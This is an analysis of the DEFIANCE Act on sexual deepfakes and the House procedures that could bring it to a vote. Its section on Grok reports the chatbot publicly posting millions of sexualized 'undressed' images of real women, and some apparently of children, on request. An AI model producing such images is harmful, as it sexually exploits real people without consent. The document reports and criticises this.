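House leaders don't appear to have given a public reason at the time. In a later press release, *Heinrich Advances Legislation to Combat Nonconsensual, Sexually-Explicit Deepfakes*, the office of Sen. Martin Heinrich, a Democratic cosponsor, blamed House Republicans for stalling the bill. Republicans controlled the House, and Johnson, as Speaker, and Jordan, as chair of the Judiciary Committee, had the most power over the bill, as they did in 2026. But the release offers no evidence that either of them decided to stop it.

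The House may also have simply run out of time in 2024. The bill arrived just before the August recess in an election year, which left a few weeks in September and the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress. Many uncontroversial bills fail for lack of time. Cruz's bill also failed to become law in that Congress, yet the House passed it the following spring. The House's inaction in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that its leaders opposed the DEFIANCE Act.

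### The 2025 version

The second attempt started under much better conditions. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025, and the next day Axios reported that advocates thought the DEFIANCE Act would pass easily. Omny Miranda Martone, head of the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, which helped write the bill, expected it to pass the Senate "very quickly" and the House a few months later, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act had.

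Advocates had some reason for optimism because the bill had sponsors from both parties and had already passed the Senate once. Free speech groups that had not supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, also supported the bill. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act had the backing of the first lady, Melania Trump, which Axios called crucial. Martone said the first lady was not involved with the DEFIANCE Act at that point.

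Durbin and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the new bills on May 21. Laurel Lee, who was not an original cosponsor in 2024, was now the lead Republican on the House bill.

The new text is mostly the same as the one the Senate passed in July 2024. The fixed sums, the 10-year time limit, the privacy protections and the harm requirement for images that nobody shares all stayed. The main differences, based on the text in the Congressional Record (2026), are these:

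- **The image must be false in a relevant way.** The 2024 text covered any realistic intimate image that somebody had made or altered with software. Read literally, this could include a real nude photo that somebody had merely brightened. Under the new text, the image must falsely represent either the person or whatever makes it intimate. The term also changed from "digital forgery" to "intimate digital forgery".
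- **Asking for a forgery is no longer enough.** In 2024, a person who knowingly "solicited" one could be liable even if it never arrived. The new text says "solicited and received", a change that Durbin's office included in its announcement, *Durbin, Graham, Reps. Ocasio-Cortez & Lee Introduce Bipartisan Legislation*.
- **The definition of an identifiable person now mentions forgeries.** This makes it harder for a defendant to argue that a victim doesn't count because the body in the image isn't hers.
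- **One of the findings is narrower.** In 2024, Congress would have found that victims are harmed when somebody produces a forgery. The new finding refers to forgeries "produced with intent to disclose". The bill still lets victims sue over images that the maker never meant to share, so the findings now give less support to the part of the bill that is hardest to defend on free speech grounds.
- **The bill does not "limit or expand" intellectual property law.** The 2024 text had no such clause.

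The intellectual property clause may matter to platforms. Section 230 doesn't protect them from intellectual property claims, and some courts have treated a person's right to control the commercial use of their likeness as intellectual property. The clause makes it harder for a victim to argue that the new right to sue is also an intellectual property right, and that Section 230 therefore doesn't protect the platform. It may also have a simpler purpose, such as reassuring film studios and other copyright owners. Durbin didn't discuss the clause when the Senate passed the bill.

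The bill now before the House is somewhat narrower than the one it left at the desk in 2024. A member who thought the earlier version was too broad would have less reason to think so now, although the objection to lawsuits in general still applies.

Martone's prediction was wrong about the Senate as well as the House. The Senate took almost eight months to pass the bill. In September 2025, while the bill was pending, Durbin again filed a version of it as an amendment to the defense policy bill. Republicans had taken control of the Senate that January, so he no longer chaired the Judiciary Committee or set its agenda.

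### Grok

Users of X had been asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women in photos since at least May 2025, and by late December this had become a trend. Some of the photos showed children. A user could reply to a photo with a short request, and Grok would post the altered image publicly in the same thread.

The most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualized images Grok produced comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million Grok produced over 11 days, starting on December 29. Using AI to help classify them, it counted 12,995 as sexualized, or about 65%, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It applied that share to the total to estimate that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images. The sample included 101 sexualized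 images that appeared to show children, which scales up to more than 23,000.

If the sample was random, chance would move the 3 million figure by only about 30,000 in either direction. The figure for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images, and a reasonable range would be about 19,000 to 28,000. A bigger source of uncertainty is how the researchers and their software decided what was "sexualized".

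In a separate analysis, The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 images that Grok had posted in the first week of January, and another to judge whether they were sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. The Decoder gives a lower figure of at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days, or at least 200,000 a day. CCDH's estimate, which also included men and children, was about 270,000 a day. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the scale was real.

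But not all of the 3 million sexualized images could lead to lawsuits under the DEFIANCE Act. An image alone usually doesn't show whether the person in it is real or consented. Many of the images that caused the scandal showed women in bikinis or underwear, and the bill doesn't cover such images unless they also show nudity or sexual conduct. Durbin himself mentioned lingerie in his speech to the Senate.

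CCDH published its estimate on January 22, nine days after the Senate passed the bill, so the estimate also can't have influenced the vote. Senators would have known about Grok from earlier news reports.

### Passage on January 13, 2026

On the morning of January 13, Durbin gave a speech about deepfakes and asked the Senate to pass S. 1837. In a statement Axios published that day in *Sen. Dick Durbin moves to fast-track AI deepfakes bill* (2026), he said nonconsensual images had "exploded on X with Grok" in the previous few weeks. In the speech, he complained that X had still not stopped Grok from making them. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, X restricted the feature the next day, but the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images.

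Neither Lummis, who was still in office, nor any other senator objected. The Senate released the bill from the Judiciary Committee and passed it unchanged, with no debate apart from Durbin's remarks. Durbin told the Senate that Graham, who couldn't be there, supported the bill.

The Grok scandal probably explains when the Senate passed the bill. Durbin's statement that day was about Grok, and the bill had been in committee since May. The scandal explains less about why the bill passed, because the Senate had passed nearly the same bill 18 months earlier without a similar scandal. Republicans had since taken control of the Senate, and still none of them objected to a Democrat's bill. This makes it harder to argue that Republicans in general find the bill unacceptable.

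Two statements in Durbin's speech could mislead a reader of the Congressional Record. In the first, he mistakenly referred to Ocasio-Cortez's version "as it passed the House", though the House had not passed it.

The second is about platforms. In 2024, Durbin assured Lummis that they faced no liability. In 2026, he complained that X and Grok didn't remove the images when people pointed them out, and told the Senate that under the bill "they can be sued for it and held civilly liable". The wording that decides who can be sued had barely changed. He may be right that victims could sue xAI for generating the images, but Section 230 would very likely protect X from liability for leaving them up. Axios pointed out in May 2025 that the bill left this protection in place.

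The contradiction matters in the House because a member who shares Lummis's concern can now quote the bill's author, who is on the other side. A committee might have resolved it by asking lawyers to testify about the text or by adding a sentence on platforms. But the Senate bypassed its Judiciary Committee both times, and the bill has apparently never had a committee vote in the House either.

The Washington Times (2026) reported that Durbin hoped the success of the TAKE IT DOWN Act would give the bill more momentum in the House this time. It added that Melania Trump could lobby for the bill as she had for the earlier act. The House also had at least twice as much time to consider the bill. It received S. 3696 with 163 days left in the 118th Congress, and by December 5, 2026, it had held S. 1837 for 326 days.

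## How the House can bring a Senate bill to a vote

The House doesn't have to vote on a bill the Senate has passed. Most ways of bringing one to the floor depend on the Speaker or other majority leaders. With a discharge petition, 218 members can force a vote against the leaders' wishes, but they can't use one on S. 1837 while the bill is at the Speaker's desk.

| Route | Who controls it | Votes needed | Could it pass S. 1837 itself? |
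|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous consent | Leaders of both parties | No objection from any member | Yes |
| Suspension of the rules | The Speaker | Two-thirds of those voting | Yes |
| Special rule | The Rules Committee and the majority leaders | A simple majority, first for the rule and then for the bill | Yes |
| Discharge petition | Any 218 members | 218 signatures, then simple majorities | No, only H.R. 3562 |

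Leaders can also attach a bill's text to a must-pass bill, one that Congress normally passes every year, such as the defense policy bill.

### What "held at the desk" allows

According to ProQuest's glossary entry *Hold the bill at the desk*, a bill held at the desk is "available for immediate consideration", but no committee holds hearings on it or writes a report. The entry adds that the second chamber often holds a bill this way when it is already working on a similar one. That fits the DEFIANCE Act only loosely, since the Judiciary Committee had apparently done nothing with the House companion.

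Although S. 1837 is available, not every member can get a vote on it just by asking. The Speaker has no deadline to act either. Under a long-standing rule in *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, the official manual of House procedure, Senate bills "may be referred" to committees, but the Speaker doesn't have to do so by a particular date. S. 1837 will stay at the desk unless the Speaker refers it to a committee or the House takes it up.

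H.R. 3562 is in the Judiciary Committee, so Jordan can schedule a hearing and a markup on it, and supporters can file a discharge petition. But the bill would still have to pass the Senate, where a single objection could delay it.

### Unanimous consent

The fastest route is for a member to ask the House to take up and pass S. 1837. If nobody objects, the bill passes within minutes. This can work even when few members are in the chamber.

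Unanimous consent is harder to use in the House than in the Senate. Under a long-standing policy, the Speaker recognizes a member to make such a request only after the party leaders and the senior committee members on both sides have cleared it. In June 2024, Durbin could make his request in the Senate without Lummis's agreement, so she had to object in public and explain why. Ocasio-Cortez can't force Johnson or Jordan to do the same, because the chair wouldn't recognize her to make the request without clearance.

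Even after a bill is cleared for unanimous consent, a member can still demand a recorded vote on final passage, because consent in the House "merely permits consideration" of the bill, according to an older edition of the House manual.

### Suspension of the rules

Suspension of the rules is still the usual route for bills with broad support. The Congressional Research Service (2011) found that 78% of the 1,946 measures the House took up in 2009 and 2010 came to the floor under suspension, and 5% under a special rule from the Rules Committee. Those figures are old, and more than half of the measures were resolutions that could not become law. More recently, the House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act under suspension in April 2025, by 409 votes to 2.

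For S. 1837, the procedure would be:

1. On a Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, the Speaker recognizes a member, who moves that the House suspend the rules and pass the bill.
2. Members debate the motion for 40 minutes, half for each side. Nobody can offer an amendment from the floor.
3. The House votes, and the bill passes if two-thirds of those voting say yes.

Jordan's committee wouldn't have to act first. According to the current House manual, the House can suspend the rules without advance notice to pass a bill that no committee has reported, or even one that nobody has introduced. Speakers have had discretion over motions to suspend the rules since 1881, and a member can't appeal if the Speaker refuses to allow one. Johnson could therefore put S. 1837 to a vote in any ordinary week when the House is meeting.

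Two-thirds of the House's 435 seats is 290, but the number of votes needed is usually lower because some seats are vacant and some members miss any given vote. In June 2026, 423 members voted on a closely fought labor bill. With the same turnout, S. 1837 would need 282 votes. If 210 Democrats voted yes, supporters would need 72 Republicans, or about a third of the Republicans who voted on the labor bill.

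Press reports in July 2026 put the number of cosponsors of H.R. 3562 at nearly 60, far below 282. That number is a poor guide to how a vote would go, since members often vote for popular bills they never cosponsored. The 409 votes for the TAKE IT DOWN Act are a better guide, but that bill doesn't create a right to sue, so some of its supporters could reasonably oppose H.R. 3562.

Suspension suits S. 1837 well because passing the Senate text unchanged would send the bill straight to the president. But more than a third of those voting can defeat the motion. A member who likes the bill but wants clearer wording on platforms would also have to vote on it as it stands. House leaders could include a change in the motion, but the Senate would then have to agree to it.

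The House could still pass the bill after a failed vote under suspension. The Speaker could allow another motion, or the leaders could bring the bill back under a special rule and pass it with a simple majority. Doubts about reaching two-thirds are therefore a weak reason to avoid a vote.

The limit of three days a week now also applies at the end of a session. Earlier versions of the rule allowed suspension motions on any of a session's last six days, but the House dropped this exception in January 2025. To use suspension on a Thursday or Friday, the House needs unanimous consent or a resolution from the Rules Committee.

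### A committee vote and a special rule

Normally, Jordan would schedule a markup of H.R. 3562, and a majority of the Judiciary Committee would vote to send the bill to the floor. The Rules Committee, which works closely with the Speaker, would then write a special rule, a resolution that sets the length of debate and determines which amendments members can offer. The House would vote on the special rule and then on the bill.

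Steve Scalise, the majority leader, favors this approach. He told the Washington Examiner that when members want him to move a bill, he first tells them, "Go talk to the chairman" (*How the once-rare 'discharge petition' is frustrating House GOP leadership*, 2026). He was speaking about bills in general, but for H.R. 3562 the chairman is Jordan.

Each floor vote needs only a simple majority (218 if all 435 members vote, or 212 if 423 do), so the House could pass a bill under a special rule even if a third of its members opposed it. Members could also settle the question of platform liability in committee. But this route can easily take weeks or months, and someone could stop the bill at any stage. If the House passed H.R. 3562 this way, the Senate would have to start again.

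One of two ways around that last problem is for the Rules Committee to write a special rule for S. 1837 itself, without waiting for Jordan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deschler's Precedents, Volume 6, Chapter 21* describes resolutions that take bills from the Speaker's table when one chamber has amended the other's text, and a special rule can do the same for a newly arrived Senate bill. This would take a few days if House leaders wanted it.

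The other way is a lesser-known rule in the *House Rules and Manual*. Once a committee has favorably reported a House bill, it can direct a member to call up a Senate bill that is "substantially the same". In principle, the Judiciary Committee could approve H.R. 3562 and then use the rule to bring up S. 1837 without needing the Speaker to schedule it. The rule excludes measures that must go through the Committee of the Whole, a special form of debate used mainly for tax and spending bills. The DEFIANCE Act mostly creates a right to sue, so it would probably qualify. But Jordan decides whether the committee votes on H.R. 3562.

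### How a discharge petition works

A discharge petition takes a measure away from a committee that hasn't acted on it. Members can file one on a bill, but they now usually file it on a special rule that they write for the bill. This lets supporters set the terms of debate. It also lets the petition continue if the committee reports the bill, which would end a petition filed on the bill itself.

The steps below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2026). A "legislative day" is usually a day when the House meets, so a week-long break doesn't count.

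1. The bill spends at least 30 legislative days in committee.
2. Supporters introduce a special rule for the bill, and the Rules Committee gets seven legislative days to act on it.
3. A member files the petition, and others sign it in the chamber while the House is in session. The Clerk, who keeps the House's records, publishes their names.
4. At 218 signatures, the Clerk freezes the list and the petition goes on a special calendar for seven more legislative days.
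5. Any signer can then announce plans to call it up, and the Speaker has to schedule it within two legislative days.
6. After 20 minutes of debate, the House votes on taking the special rule away from the Rules Committee. If that passes, the House votes on the special rule and then on the bill, all by simple majority.

A discharge petition needs 218 signatures even when seats are vacant, and nonvoting delegates from places such as Washington, D.C., can't sign. Members can remove their names until the petition reaches 218. They can't call up a petition in the last six days of a session. An earlier Congressional Research Service report noted that after the House has acted on a discharge motion, members can't bring another on substantially the same bill in that session.

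### Whether a petition could reach S. 1837

A discharge petition cannot currently bring S. 1837, the Senate's DEFIANCE Act, to a vote. The discharge rule in the U.S. House of Representatives manual allows a petition to take a bill from a committee that has had it for 30 legislative days, and no committee has S. 1837.

Members also can't force a vote on S. 1837 by discharging a special rule for it. A committee must have reported the bill named in the rule or held it for 30 legislative days, and S. 1837 meets neither condition. *House Practice*, the House's guide to its procedure, describes the same requirement for special rules that members try to discharge.

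While S. 1837 is held at the desk, Johnson can schedule it immediately, but members can't use a discharge petition to force a vote on it. The House commonly holds Senate bills at the desk, and avoiding petitions may not be the reason. If Johnson referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee, the count of 30 legislative days would start then, not in January 2026.

Supporters could use a petition to bring up H.R. 3562, which passed the 30-day mark long ago. Leaders sometimes write special rules under which the House debates its own bill and then switches to the Senate's, so that the Senate doesn't have to vote again. Supporters don't seem able to use a petition to switch from H.R. 3562 to S. 1837 in this way, because members can't use one for a special rule that provides for considering more than one bill. The presiding officer would have to decide if somebody tried it.

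A successful petition would therefore probably end with the House passing H.R. 3562 and sending it to the Senate. House leaders could avoid a second Senate vote by letting S. 1837 pass as well, since the House would have just approved the same provisions, but they would not be required to do so.

### The labor bill that members forced to a vote

A petition recently worked for the Faster Labor Contracts Act, which would make employers start negotiating soon after workers form a union. If the two sides had no contract after 90 days, federal mediators could step in, and an arbitrator could eventually settle the terms, according to NPR's *House approves labor-friendly bill with support from 20 Republicans* (2026).

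The dates below come from the bill tracker Legilist, and the signatures from the Clerk of the House's *Discharge Petition No. 19* (2026):

- **March 26:** The special rule for the bill went to the Rules Committee.
- **April 20:** Donald Norcross, a New Jersey Democrat, filed the petition, and 40 members signed it that day.
- **April 30:** The petition had 199 signatures. Mike Lawler of New York was the only Republican among them.
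- **May 14:** It had 214 signatures, from 210 Democrats and four Republicans.
- **May 20:** It went on the discharge calendar, having reached 218.
- **June 9:** Norcross called it up. The House voted 220–199 to discharge the special rule and 221–201 to adopt it, and then passed the bill by 230 to 193.

The whole process took 75 days. Democrats supplied most of the signatures in under two weeks, and the last 19 took almost three.

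At most eight Republicans signed the petition, because four were among the first 214 names and only four places remained. But 20 Republicans voted for the bill, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *20 House Republicans Helped Pass Pro-Union bill* (2026). Some Republicans were evidently willing to vote for the bill but not to help Democrats bring it to the floor. Members who like the DEFIANCE Act could be similarly reluctant to sign a petition for it.

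Other petitions in this Congress show how much the timing can vary. Legilist's records for a petition on federal workers' union rights and one on health insurance tax credits give these dates:

| Subject | Filed | On the calendar | Signer announced plans to call it up | Days from filing to announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Federal workers' union rights | June 4, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | December 9, 2025 | 188 |
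| Health insurance tax credits | November 12, 2025 | December 17, 2025 | January 6, 2026 | 55 |
| Labor contracts | April 20, 2026 | May 20, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 50 |

Collecting signatures took from one month to more than five. Each petition then waited about three weeks on the calendar, although the rule requires only seven legislative days. A petition started in December 2026 would almost certainly be too late for this Congress.

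### How often petitions succeed

For most of their history, discharge petitions have rarely succeeded. Members filed 563 between 1931 and 2002. The House adopted 26 of them and considered another 42 by other means. These figures come from a column by the congressional scholar Don Wolfensberger, excerpted by Claremont McKenna College.

The 119th Congress has been very different. The labor petition was the seventh to reach 218 signatures, according to CBS News' *House passes pro-union bill after 20 Republicans defy party* (2026). Four days later, the Washington Examiner counted eight out of 23 filed, so either another petition had reached 218 by then or the two outlets counted differently. Six had led to a measure passing the House. Petitions have succeeded mainly because the Republican majority is so small that a united Democratic Party needs only a handful of Republican signatures.

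These measures often pass the House but go no further. By mid-June, only one of the six had become law, the act requiring the government to release its files on the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Two petitions from the previous Congress also led to laws, on disaster tax relief and Social Security. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House passed all three laws under suspension of the rules rather than through the procedure the petitions had set up. Once 218 members had signed a petition, a vote was hard to avoid, and suspension let the House hold it under an ordinary procedure.

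The best argument for a discharge petition on the DEFIANCE Act is that it might persuade Speaker Johnson to put the Senate bill, S. 1837, to a vote under suspension of the rules. The petition could only target the House bill, H.R. 3562, but if the House passed S. 1837 instead, the Senate wouldn't have to act again.

House leaders don't always give in to discharge petitions. The Denver Gazette's *House GOP leadership fights back against discharge petitions* (2025) reported that Johnson and other Republicans had tried several ways to block them that year. Luna's petition to let new parents vote remotely reached 218 signatures, but the House set it aside and adopted a different arrangement for absent members.

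Republicans who sign can also face pressure from their own party. Virginia Foxx of North Carolina, who chairs the Rules Committee, told the Washington Examiner that "nobody should ever sign a discharge petition if you're in the majority." *The Discharge Petition Process Is a Way to Break the Legislative Logjam*, in the newsletter exiledpolicy, reports that she also wanted contributions back from Republicans on the party's list of members in competitive races. That list included Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and Lawler, who both cosponsor the DEFIANCE Act.

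### Whether the bill's supporters could find 218 signatures

If the 210 Democrats who signed the labor petition also signed one for H.R. 3562, the new petition would need eight more signatures. This estimate is more useful than one based on the bill's nearly 60 cosponsors, which makes it look about 160 names short.

At least ten Republicans have cosponsored H.R. 3562. Besides Lee and Luna, FastDemocracy lists Lawler, Fitzpatrick, Nancy Mace, Max Miller, Jeff Van Drew, Claudia Tenney, Nicole Malliotakis and Chuck Edwards. Five of the ten have already signed or filed discharge petitions in this Congress. Lawler, Fitzpatrick and Miller signed the labor petition, Mace signed the one on the Epstein files, and Luna has filed two.

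A petition filed early in 2026 would have had a realistic chance, but it would have needed nearly every Democrat and at least three more Republicans willing to defy their leaders. Some cosponsors might have refused, since signing a petition carries much more political risk than cosponsoring a bill.

There is no sign that anyone filed a discharge petition for the DEFIANCE Act. The Clerk of the House lists ten petitions that members filed between March and November 2025, and none names the bill. Petitions 11, 19, 20, 22 and 24 to 27, the last of which dates from August 31, 2026, don't name it either. Their subjects include stock trading by members of Congress, veterans' pay and the labeling of honey. A petition for such a widely publicized bill would probably also have made the news.

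A few petitions are harder to identify because they use bills with vague titles. The Clerk of the House's *Discharge Petition No. 24* (2026), which Raskin filed, concerns a bill "to govern on behalf of the American people", and the Epstein petition used a bill "to advance responsible policies". Members can let a bill like this sit in committee for 30 legislative days and later use a special rule to replace its text. In theory, such a petition could contain the DEFIANCE Act, but the act's supporters would have little reason to use one because H.R. 3562 has been eligible under its own name since 2025.

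### Signs that the bill is moving

Bill trackers are a poor guide to whether a vote is coming. S. 1837 could go from the desk to final passage in one afternoon, and its status would still be "held at the desk" that morning. These would be better signs:

- **The majority leader's weekly schedule lists S. 1837 under suspension.** This would be the clearest sign of an imminent vote. The leaders can add bills at short notice, so a week's schedule without it doesn't completely rule out a vote.
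- **The Rules Committee announces a meeting on S. 1837.** A vote could follow within days.
- **The Judiciary Committee schedules a markup of H.R. 3562.** This would show that Jordan was willing to let the bill advance, but a floor vote could still be weeks away.
- **A member introduces a special rule for H.R. 3562.** That would suggest that supporters had stopped waiting for the leaders and were preparing a petition.

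More cosponsors, another press conference or a friendly comment from a leader would be much weaker evidence that a vote is coming, because none of these puts the bill on the schedule. Referral of S. 1837 to the Judiciary Committee would more likely be a setback than progress, because Jordan would then have both the House and Senate versions. A bill tracker would still show the referral as a change in status, which could look like progress.

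## What House leaders said and did between January and December 2026

House Speaker Mike Johnson publicly backed the DEFIANCE Act within days of the Senate passing it. Garcia's analysis for the British news site The Independent, *AOC's bill to ban deepfake AI porn passed the Senate*, quoted him as saying he was "certainly in favor of it." The rest of the headline was a question about why the House was taking so long. The question was a little harsh, since the House had had S. 1837 for only a few days, but the House had also let the 2024 version die.

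Johnson added that "we've got to find the vote tally." He probably meant that House leaders had to count the bill's supporters before scheduling a vote, as leaders usually do. Under suspension of the rules, the bill would need two-thirds of those voting to pass. But he also said that the issue "should be a big bipartisan concern," so he doesn't seem to have expected much trouble. No House leader appears to have said since whether anyone made a count or what the result was.

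Johnson said his reasons were protecting children online and stopping "these abuses." He didn't ask for changes to the bill or say when the House might vote.

Ocasio-Cortez told The Independent that she had spoken with Johnson and that moving the bill was now "just about having those conversations." Nancy Mace, a Republican cosponsor, said she had just had to get an explicit Grok-generated image of herself taken down and that Congress needed "to be moving fast on this." Garcia pointed out that Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, had promised on New Year's Day to support Republicans, but presented no evidence that this had affected the bill.

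### The press conference on January 22

Nine days after the Senate passed the bill, Ocasio-Cortez, Lee and Hilton held a press conference at the Capitol. The Republicans who attended included Lee, Mace, Anna Paulina Luna, Claudia Tenney of New York and Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa.

Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said she had had "positive and encouraging conversations" with Johnson and urged him to put the bill to a vote as quickly as possible, according to her office's transcript. She told the crowd that "it will be signed into law."

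Lee described a slower route. She was "very optimistic" that the Judiciary Committee would soon consider the bill, which would then go to the floor, Mollenkamp reported in *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill*. Axios' *Paris Hilton joins AOC in fight against AI porn* reported the same plan.

The two sponsors were therefore asking for different things on the same day. Johnson could have put S. 1837 to a vote that month without involving the committee. Lee's plan fits H.R. 3562, which was already in committee. It's unclear whether Lee preferred this route or was passing on what House leaders had told her. If the plan was theirs, they had already decided in January to wait for Jordan.

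Lee also tried to reassure people who worried about lawsuits against platforms. "It is not a cause of action against a tech company," she said, adding that the bill didn't affect Section 230. Durbin had just told the Senate the opposite about X and Grok. Lee was right about Section 230, but her first claim was too broad because the bill doesn't exempt companies.

According to Mollenkamp, Lee was confident that "extensive work" had dealt with any First Amendment problems. Ocasio-Cortez told the Washington Examiner that supporters had answered the concerns about the 2024 bill. She said they were "OK on that front" regarding tech companies. Neither sponsor mentioned any change that House leaders still wanted.

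Ocasio-Cortez told the Washington Examiner that the bill had passed "at the end of 2024," when supporters were having "real breakthroughs" but ran out of time. The Senate had actually passed it that July, so the House had more time than her account suggests. She expected a better reception in 2026 because the bill had arrived earlier in the year.

She also played down her own role, saying of the bill, "I don't think it's about individual credit," according to Garcia in *Paris Hilton joins forces with AOC to push for new law*. She told the Washington Examiner she would put aside her differences with the White House and attend a signing ceremony there. At that point she was making it fairly easy, at least in public, for Republicans to share the credit.

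Luna told Garcia that "you have to be able to put pressure on your own party," which she said both she and Ocasio-Cortez did.

Most of the optimism that day came from the bill's supporters. House Republican leaders didn't respond to the Washington Examiner's request for comment. Garcia reported that Johnson had "gotten behind the legislation," which matches his earlier interview, but there was still no date for a vote or a committee meeting.

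Supporters also hoped for help from the White House. Citing a source familiar with the event, Axios reported that the White House had held a discussion earlier that day on AI's harms and benefits that included victims of sexual abuse. Advocates told Axios that Melania Trump would be a key voice for the bill, but her office didn't respond to a request for comment.

### February to June

Johnson didn't schedule a vote in the spring, and there is no sign that Jordan held a hearing or a markup. Neither man appears to have given a public reason during these months.

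Press coverage also seems to have declined. On February 27, a Washington attorney called the bill a "smart, necessary shield against digital abuse" in Bloomberg Government's *Paris Hilton Is the Legal Voice We Need for Deepfake Concerns* (2026).

A lack of time was a plausible excuse for how House leaders handled the bill in late 2024, but it is a much weaker one for February to June 2026, when the House had most of the year ahead of it.

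It could still explain part of the spring delay if Jordan's committee was busy and Johnson wanted to wait for the committee. But then Jordan would probably have at least scheduled a hearing, since Lee said in January that she hoped the committee would take up the bill soon.

### OpenAI's endorsement

By July 1, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had endorsed the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's undated announcement, *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement Of DEFIANCE Act*, describes the bill as having passed the Senate again in this Congress, so OpenAI must have endorsed it after January 13.

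The word "first" in the title is debatable because the same announcement lists Microsoft, which also develops AI, among the bill's supporters. The list also includes Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the dating app Bumble.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called the bill "smart legislation" and "a way to hold people to account," and hoped the House would pass it. Durbin likewise spoke of suing "the perpetrators." OpenAI has an interest in this reading of the bill because it offers image-generating tools and would rather victims sued the people who misuse those tools than sued OpenAI.

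The endorsement made it harder to argue that the AI industry as a whole opposed the bill. It is much weaker evidence about the position of xAI, whose chatbot had prompted the Senate to act and which would be more exposed to lawsuits.

Lee thanked OpenAI for its support but gave no new date for the committee to take up the bill. Durbin asked the House "to finally advance" it. The endorsement didn't lead to any recorded action in the House, but it was still part of the public debate in the fall. Semblen cites a November 18 CNBC report for the company's view that the House should pass the bill.

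### What Johnson, Jordan and Lee said in July

By July, Ocasio-Cortez sounded less encouraged. When The Independent asked about the bill, she said people should "ask Jim Jordan" why it hadn't moved, according to The Daily Wire.

Later that month, apparently on July 21, Johnson told reporters that he supported the bill but was unsure of its status in committee. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, repeated his remarks from Politico. On July 23, Raw Story, a left-leaning outlet, relayed Politico's interviews with Jordan and Lee.

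Jordan acknowledged that no committee action was planned. "We're talking to Laurel [Lee] about it," he said. He called the bill a "very important piece of legislation" but gave no timeline, and he doesn't appear to have promised to vote for it.

Lee said she had "growing concern" about the delay. People working on the bill had anonymously described to Politico Republican reluctance to give Ocasio-Cortez a victory. Lee seems from context to have been referring to this reluctance when she said, "I do not think, on any level, that should be a barrier" to a vote.

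Johnson referred to the committee. Jordan, who runs it, said he was talking to Lee, and Lee wanted a vote. None of them said what still had to happen before the House could hold one.

Johnson's answer is the strangest of the three, because the Senate-passed bill had been at his own desk for six months, not in a committee.

Johnson may have been thinking of H.R. 3562 and, like Majority Leader Steve Scalise, have expected the committee chairman to deal with it first. Or he may not have followed the bill closely, since a Speaker deals with more legislation than he can track in detail.

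Neither explanation fits very well with his earlier statements. In January he was talking about finding votes, the last thing leaders do before a bill goes to the floor, but in July he was talking about a committee, which normally comes earlier. S. 1837 hadn't moved in the meantime. A less charitable reading is that citing the committee let him support the bill without taking responsibility for the delay, but his words alone can't establish that.

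Jordan and Lee could have been discussing when the committee would meet, or changes to the text. Changes would be a bigger problem because the Senate would have to approve them. But Lee had said in January that the main legal questions were settled, and Jordan didn't name any part of the bill he objected to.

Of the July statements, Lee's is probably the best evidence that the bill was in trouble. Ocasio-Cortez had political reasons to criticize Republican leaders, but Lee was a Republican in talks with Jordan and had been "very optimistic" six months earlier. Even she, however, seems to have asked only for a vote.

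### Hilton's return on November 17

House leaders appear to have said nothing more in public about the bill before the midterm elections on November 3. Hilton returned to the Capitol two weeks after the elections. Ocasio-Cortez and Lee joined her, according to Open Magazine's *‘Over 50 Million Impacted’* (2026), so the bill still had its Republican sponsor's public support.

Hilton now addressed Johnson, Scalise and Jordan by name, asking, "Will you allow this to continue to happen to your colleagues?" YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026) quotes her question, but the activist site is openly hostile to the Republican leadership, so the article's quotations are more useful than its explanations. Hilton also warned that supporters would have to start from zero if the bill didn't pass by the end of the year, according to CNN Chile's *Paris Hilton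 urge al Congreso de EE.UU. a aprobar la ley* (2026).

Hilton met Johnson the same day. As she left his office, she told the celebrity news site TMZ that the meeting had gone very well (*Paris Hilton Meets with House Speaker Mike Johnson*, 2026). Johnson and his office don't appear to have commented publicly on it.

It's hard to conclude much from Hilton's description. She didn't report a promise or a date, and she had good reason to be polite about the Speaker because she still needed his help. Ocasio-Cortez had described her own talks with Johnson as "positive and encouraging" in January, and ten months later there had still been no vote. After the meeting with Hilton, though, Johnson very likely knew what the bill's supporters wanted from him.

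### The count of women in Congress

At the November event, Hilton said that 83 of the 156 women in the 119th Congress, or 53%, "have sexual deepfakes online right now." In *Paris Hilton calls on US Congress to pass Defiance Act* (2026), the Indian news agency IANS described this as the finding of a study. Hilton said in the speech that her team had done the research to prepare for the event.

Her team doesn't appear to have published its method, so it's unclear which websites it searched, how it decided that an image was sexual, and how it checked that the image was fake and showed the right woman.

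In late 2024, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies online disinformation, searched eleven prominent websites that specialize in sexual deepfakes. Its report, *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, lists 35,239 mentions of 26 members. Of these members, 25 were women, nearly one in six of the women in Congress, and one was a man, out of 386 men.

YAC News compared the two counts and concluded that the number of women affected had more than tripled. The number may well have grown, since tools such as Grok have made these images much easier to produce. But the comparison can't show by how much:

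- The American Sunlight Project searched only eleven specialist sites. Hilton's team may have searched more widely, including social networks, and would then have found more women even if nothing had changed.
- The counts cover different Congresses, so some of the women are different.
- The sites removed all or nearly all the material about many of the members soon after the American Sunlight Project notified them. An image that was online in 2024 may not have been there for Hilton's team to count in 2026.
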